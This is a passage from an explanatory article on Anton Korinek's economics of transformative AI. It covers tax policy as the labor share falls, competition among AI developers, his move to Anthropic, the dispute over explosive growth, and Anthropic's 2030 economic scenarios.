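| Labor share | Tax rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue, share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 77 percent | 46 percent |
| 30 percent | 87 percent | 26 percent |
| 10 percent | 95 percent | 10 percent |

All US taxes raise about 25 percent of GDP. With these numbers, if the labor share fell below about 29 percent, no tax rate on labor alone could raise that much.

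Korinek and Lee Lockwood, his colleague at Virginia, would tax consumption first. They estimate that the United States could replace all its taxes with a 37.5 percent consumption tax. By their formula, this is equivalent to a 27 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 27 percent tax on existing wealth. A consumption tax also falls on people who live off their capital, and it does not penalize saving because the rate is the same whenever they spend. A tax on the ordinary return to capital does penalize saving, so they would use it only as a supplement. They also favor taxing rents, which are returns beyond what it takes to attract an investment, as the 2017 paper did for land.

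In this first stage, governments would tax the AI services that households buy, but generally not the robots and computers that firms use in production. This appears to conflict with the case for steering technology, in which a robot tax protects wages. Most of the conflict disappears if governments steer technology while labor is still valuable and stop trying to raise demand for workers once it is not.

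In a second stage, autonomous AGI systems would use a growing share of output for their own purposes, leaving too little human consumption to tax. The government would then tax the systems' capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent a year. With a different assumption about how willing people are to postpone consumption, the best rate is about 11 percent, so neither figure is much of a guide to an actual tax.

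Before either stage, governments could also buy shares in AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund. The shares would earn modest returns if AI fell short of expectations, but if it displaced labor on a large scale, they would probably pay out most when wage taxes were raising too little revenue.

Weinzierl agrees that consumption taxes will probably grow, but finds the second stage puzzling. If people still control the AI systems, taxing capital is hardly radical, since most countries already tax dividends and corporate profits. If people no longer control the systems, he asks why the systems would let anyone tax them. Korinek and Lockwood assume the power to tax in their harvesting model, which leaves out the hardest part of the problem.

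Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, questions how soon the first stage will matter. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), he notes that in Anthropic's most extreme scenario for 2030, the labor share drops by a quarter but higher GDP leaves total labor income almost unchanged. Korinek and Lockwood accept that labor income could rise in absolute terms, but argue that greater inequality would still be a reason to seek other revenue. Tabarrok's point is a good reason not to expect an immediate collapse in revenue, but it is less reassuring about full automation, which in Korinek and Suh's model pushes wages down to what a machine earns.

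### Competition among AI developers

Korinek wrote about market power with the researcher Jai Vipra in *Concentrating Intelligence*, published in the journal *Economic Policy* in January 2025, and he draws on the article in his list of challenges. Building AGI takes enormous computing resources, vast amounts of data and scarce specialists. A large developer can spread these costs over many customers, while a newcomer must pay them before it has any customers. One firm or a few may therefore come to dominate the market and could then extend their power into other industries, especially if they have close ties to large technology companies. Korinek considers remedies including mandatory data sharing, rules that make rival systems work together, and broader access to computing power.

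These remedies may conflict with safety. Korinek notes that everyone would benefit from safe AGI, while only a few developers would bear the cost of making it safe. Stronger competition could leave each of them with less money and time for that work, and mandatory sharing could spread dangerous capabilities. He wants regulators to address both safety and competition but does not say what they should do when the two conflict.

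### From outside adviser to Anthropic

Korinek did most of this work from universities and research institutes. In August 2022 he was a Rubenstein Fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and economics of AI lead at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organization. He still listed GovAI as an affiliation in September 2024. He was a visiting fellow at Brookings in late 2025, and Brookings now lists him as a former nonresident senior fellow on its page for Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026). In August 2025 he launched the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative at the University of Virginia. It runs scenario-planning workshops across the university.

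By then he was advising Anthropic. Hendrick (2025) reported on 11 June, in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*, that the company had named him one of ten members of its new Economic Advisory Council. Korinek described the unpaid job as guiding research and commenting on Anthropic's assessments of its own economic impact. Brookings stated on its page for Korinek and Lockwood's *Public finance in the age of AI* that Anthropic had no input into the analysis and no right to review the recommendations.

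In 2026 Anthropic announced that Korinek would take leave from his professorship to join its economic research team and lead an effort on how transformative AI could reshape economic activity. The team is part of the Anthropic Institute, which the company set up to study the effects of powerful AI and report on them publicly. Anthropic made the announcement by 16 March, when Campus Technology covered it in *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026). The company did not disclose his start date, his pay, the length of his leave or any terms on publication. In September, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026), a University of Virginia profile, described him as heading research on transformative AI at Anthropic while still co-directing the Virginia initiative.

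In July 2026, the *Washington Post* reporter Nitasha Tiku covered the move in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, an article about economists leaving universities for AI companies. Tiku (2026) wrote that Korinek and two others had been hired "since May," which conflicts with the March announcement unless she meant when they started work. Molly Kinder, a former Brookings researcher, told Tiku she was confident the new hires would push for more public data, but said the public would lose if the economists could no longer speak freely.

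Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund that Anthropic supports, more bluntly compared the economists' position to that of an Exxon employee writing about climate change. He said former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers would not let them publish, but he did not name the companies, so his account is not evidence about Anthropic in particular. Stephen Casper of Harvard argued that the influence starts earlier, because academics who might want a job at an AI company may adjust their research in advance. If he is right, an unpaid advisory seat and a promise not to review papers would not remove the problem.

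Anthropic defends its research by saying it informs the public even when the findings reflect badly on AI. Jack Clark, who heads the institute, said in May that the work helps "produce better data for the world."

It is hard to tell from Korinek's work alone whether AI developers have influenced it. In a tax paper finished in December 2025, he and Lockwood advise against early taxes on computing power, advice that suits AI developers. But it follows from a standard result that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971, and they also support heavy taxes on monopoly profits and, eventually, a tax on AGI capital. Competition policy would be a tougher test of Korinek's independence, because calling for mandatory data sharing could now hurt his own employer. His article with Vipra came out five months before his advisory appointment at Anthropic became public.

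## Economists' responses and the dispute over explosive growth, 2024–2026

The 18 percent growth rate in Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy comes from machines building more machines, with no improvement in technology. If AI also did research, growth could keep accelerating, because better technology would raise output, which would fund more computers and laboratories to improve technology further. Economists call this explosive growth, and they disagree about whether ordinary obstacles would stop it. Korinek has worked with people on both sides. In 2026 he co-wrote one paper in which automating a modest share of work can set off explosive growth, and another, with a prominent skeptic, in which automated research has little effect before 2030.

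### When research feeds on itself

Korinek and Suh added research to their 2024 model as an extension. Output Y and technology A follow

Y = A · K<sub>Y</sub><sup>Φ</sup> · L<sub>Y</sub><sup>1−Φ</sup>

dA/dt = A<sup>θ</sup> · K<sub>A</sub><sup>Γ</sup> · L<sub>A</sub><sup>1−Γ</sup>

The subscripts separate the capital and labor used in production from those used in research. Φ is still the automated share of production tasks, and Γ is the automated share of research tasks, which may be lower if research is more complex. θ is the effect of past knowledge on new discovery. It is positive if earlier discoveries help researchers and negative if they have used up the easy ideas. Growth explodes once

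Γ / [(1−Φ)(1−θ)] > 1

To see why, suppose the economy adds 1 percent to its capital. This raises output by Φ percent through production, and through research it eventually raises technology, and therefore output, by another Γ/(1−θ) percent. If these gains total more than 1 percent, output grows faster than capital, and each round of investment makes a larger one possible.

Korinek's later work uses a value of 3.1 for 1−θ, taken from a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on how ideas become harder to find. At that value, each time technology doubles, society needs about 8.6 times as much research to keep technology growing at the same rate.

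| Automated research tasks (Γ) | Automated production tasks (Φ) | Ratio | Long-run output gain from 1 percent more capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 80 percent | 0.81 | 0.96 percent |
| 50 percent | 90 percent | 1.61 | 1.06 percent |
| 100 percent | 40 percent | 0.54 | 0.72 percent |
| 10 percent | 97 percent | 1.08 | 1.00 percent |

The third row roughly describes today's economy with fully automated research, since Φ in this version of the model is also capital's share of income, about 40 percent in the United States. Growth in that row falls well short of an explosion. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude from the wider literature that automating research alone may not transform growth, whereas fully automating production would raise it dramatically. In the last row, which is just over the threshold, people still do 90 percent of research tasks.

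Past the threshold, output becomes infinite in finite time, which cannot happen in reality. Korinek and Suh expect fixed factors such as minerals to eventually limit both production and research, but they did not build a model with both effects. In the baseline model, wages collapse to A, the output of a single machine. If A grows rapidly, as it can in the extension, wages rise with it, even as labor's share of income shrinks.

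To keep the mathematics manageable, Korinek and Suh also set the elasticity of substitution between tasks to 1 in the proof, instead of 0.5, which removes the baseline's most important limit on growth. At 1, enough machines can always make up for a shortage of human work, so the tasks that only people can do no longer cap output. They also ran a simulation with a more general production function, and growth still became explosive shortly after year ten, but they did not relax the assumption for research.

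### Chips, software and a 13 percent threshold

That formula treats technology as one thing. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) divide it into sectors whose discoveries help one another. Better software makes AI a better researcher, and AI researchers can then improve software, chips and everything else. In a second, economic loop, higher output pays for more research and more computing power. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research.

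Korinek, of the University of Virginia, wrote the paper with Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought and two doctoral students, Basil Halperin of MIT and Thomas Houlden of Columbia. Applying their condition requires knowing the labor share, how quickly ideas become harder to find in each technology sector, and the share of tasks automated in each part of the economy.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues estimate that automating only 13 percent of tasks in every sector would be enough to cause explosive growth, and that automating 8 percent would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Chip research matters most, because its returns have diminished much more slowly than those of other fields. Automating a task there contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production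 of final goods.

In Korinek and Suh's formula, however, if machines took over the same 13 percent of what people now do in both production and research, the ratio would be about 0.08, far below 1. The low threshold therefore appears to depend on the loops through software and chips, and especially on chip research continuing to produce gains as it has through six decades of Moore's law.

Automating 13 percent of human tasks would also be a large change. Like the earlier extension, this calculation sets the elasticity between tasks to 1, so the labor share would fall from 60 percent of income to about 52. The US labor share fell by only a little over four points in the four decades after 1980.

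Even after the threshold is crossed, growth may take many decades to become explosive if the feedback loops are only just strong enough. In one simulation, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere, and the explosion comes within six years. They describe this as a back-of-the-envelope illustration, and it leaves out bottlenecks.

### Why other economists expect less

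In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) compare MIT economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add less than 2 percent to US GDP over ten years with others' view that the world economy could grow by more than 30 percent a year. In his lecture on transformative AI, Korinek summed up Acemoglu's view as that AI "is essentially BS."

That is unfair to Acemoglu's method, which Korinek himself now uses. It adds up the cost savings on each task, weighted by how much the economy spends on that task:

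productivity gain ≈ labor share × share of tasks AI can affect × share of that work done with AI × saving each time

With a labor share of 0.6, productivity rises by about 0.7 percent if AI can affect 20 percent of tasks, handles 20 percent of that work and saves 0.30 (in logarithms) each time. Raising the last three numbers to 50 percent, 60 percent and 0.80 increases the gain to about 14 percent. Acemoglu's small estimate thus reflects his inputs more than his theory. The formula leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of discovery, which is the starting point of the case for explosive growth.

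Slow adoption reduces the gain in the same formula. If firms use AI for a third as much of the work, the gain is a third as large. In late 2025, 18 percent of US firms used AI, and most of those used it for only a few tasks. Major technologies have historically taken a long time to spread, but workers have taken up language models unusually quickly.

People may keep some jobs because customers prefer human workers. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* gives the example of coffee shops, where many customers would probably still choose a human barista over an equally capable robot. But an economist interviewed for the article, who was skeptical of Davidson's forecast of 30 percent growth, conceded that robots able to match people physically and mentally could bring "really rapid growth."

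Bottlenecks are a more serious objection to Korinek's models. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford argued in a 2026 paper that weak links will restrain the growth explosion. As Davidson and colleagues explain the argument, each additional AI worker becomes less valuable as their number grows, because output increasingly depends on tasks that only people can do. The growth caused by AI then gradually fades.

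In Korinek and Suh's own baseline, machines start out doing 61 percent of tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, so even an infinite number of machines would raise output by only about 52 percent. If machines did 80 percent of tasks, the ceiling would be almost six times the starting output. Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity below 0.5, which lowers the ceiling.

Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks matter, but reply that they need not prevent explosive growth if machines take over new tasks quickly enough. The baseline model supports this, but the condition is demanding. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1 percent a year, the ceiling on output rises by about 2 percent a year, which is ordinary growth. For growth to keep accelerating with technology fixed, automation would have to keep accelerating too. Korinek adds that people can often work around a shortage, for example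 by inventing methods that need less energy when energy is scarce.

Many economists seem to expect powerful AI without explosive growth. In a March 2026 Forecasting Research Institute survey by Karger, Kuusela and coauthors, economists gave a 61.4 percent probability to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. They forecast growth of only 3.5 percent even if progress was rapid. Experts differed more over the effects of capable AI than over its arrival, so agreement on when AGI will come would not settle the argument about growth.

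Concern about the subject has still spread. In July, more than 200 economists and technology leaders, including over a dozen Nobel laureates, signed a statement urging economists and policymakers to "act now to understand the economics of transformative AI." Korinek and his three co-authors were among the first to sign the statement, which did not commit signers to a growth forecast.

### Three scenarios for 2030

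In September 2026 Korinek and Jones put a range of views into a single model in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, written with Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory. The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, such as managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff, hold 62 percent of US jobs. The second group is everyone else, including electricians and cooks. In the model, AI affects only the tasks of cognitive workers.

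All three scenarios start from the same estimates that, in mid-2026, AI could affect 14 percent of the economy's tasks and handled about a tenth of that work. The 14 percent comes from observed use of Claude, so it is only a proxy for AI use in general. The 2030 inputs are assumptions.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | | |
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
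| Share of that work done with AI | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
| Share of AI work done without a worker | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32.4 percent |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
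| Labor share (60 percent without AI) | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |
| Average wage compared with no AI | +0.7 percent | +2.1 percent | +9.7 percent |
| Cognitive wage compared with no AI | +0.4 percent | −0.3 percent | −11.5 percent |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1 percent | +5.9 percent | +33.6 percent |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9 percent | 4.5 percent | 17.9 percent |
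| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

The economists' 3.5 percent forecast for rapid progress falls between the modest and substantial scenarios. The extreme scenario's 15.4 percent is close to the 18 percent in Korinek and Suh's model, but it comes from a different source, the rapid spread of AI through existing cognitive work. This growth must weaken as such work runs out.

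Average wages do not collapse, largely because AI automates only part of the economy. Even in the extreme scenario, AI does only 30 percent of all work by 2030, about half of what cognitive workers did in 2025. People still do the physical work, and their pay rises because physical work complements cognitive work, which has become cheaper. Automation also saves more than it did in the 2024 model, where a machine was only as productive as the worker it replaced. In the new model's extreme scenario, automating a task cuts its cost by 55 percent before any change in wages or the return on capital.

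Workers keep more of this gain if the economy can add capital easily. The productivity gain is split between wages w and the rental price of capital r:

0.6 · (change in w) + 0.4 · (change in r) ≈ productivity gain

In the substantial scenario, productivity rises by about 3 percent. If capital were plentiful, the return on capital would not change and wages would rise by about 5.5 percent. Because capital is somewhat scarce, the return rises by 4.6 percent and wages rise by only about 2 percent. If the supply of capital responded a third as strongly as the main calculations assume, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2 percent lower than without AI.

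The result for cognitive workers depends just as much on how quickly their pay adjusts. The 11.5 percent drop assumes that employers close half the gap to the market-clearing wage in a year. If pay adjusted immediately, cognitive wages would fall by 42 percent, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If it adjusted very slowly, their wages would be 2.8 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent would be unemployed. The wage figures can therefore look reassuring only because the damage shows up as unemployment.

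Automated research adds very little by 2030 because the model ties research spending to GDP, so AI increases research only as fast as it increases the size of the economy. In the extreme scenario, the extra research eventually raises the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but that takes decades, and the gain by 2030 is 0.6 percent. New ideas do not make AI itself more capable in this model, and any self-improvement has to be assumed in the inputs. The model therefore cannot produce the explosion that Davidson and colleagues describe, and its small research gain is not evidence against one. Anthropic's paper acknowledges this limitation and calls its research effects a likely lower bound.

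Tabarrok is right that total labor income hardly changes in the extreme scenario, where it rises by 0.5 percent. The rise in the average wage is less encouraging than it looks, because the average covers only people who still have jobs.

Tabarrok's total also doesn't show a large shift of income between workers. Cognitive workers as a group earn 31 percent less, and other workers' gains slightly exceed that loss. Capital income rises by 81 percent. To restore the cognitive workers' income, the government would have to move about 9 percent of GDP to them, close to the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare. Everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off than without AI.

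Compensation would be much harder if AI replaced many workers without making their tasks much cheaper. In one such scenario, with scarce capital and no new human tasks, GDP is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84 percent of the gain. Tabarrok's reassurance therefore depends on AI being very productive as well as very disruptive.

The model leaves out several things that could make the transition worse, including financial crises and AI catastrophes. It assumes that laid-off workers do not cause further layoffs by cutting their spending, and that those who find work in another occupation immediately earn its full wage. It also excludes rapid advances in robotics, so it does not cover full automation. This exclusion is the main reason the scenarios stop at 2030.

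Korinek and his co-authors assign no probabilities to the scenarios and write that they cannot yet rule any of them out. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios comes after 2027. They also asked 10,980 US adults what they expected from AI and ran the answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher in 2030 than without AI. But only 3,259 people answered every question needed for the calculation, and the middle half of their answers implied GDP gains ranging from 3 to 19 percent.
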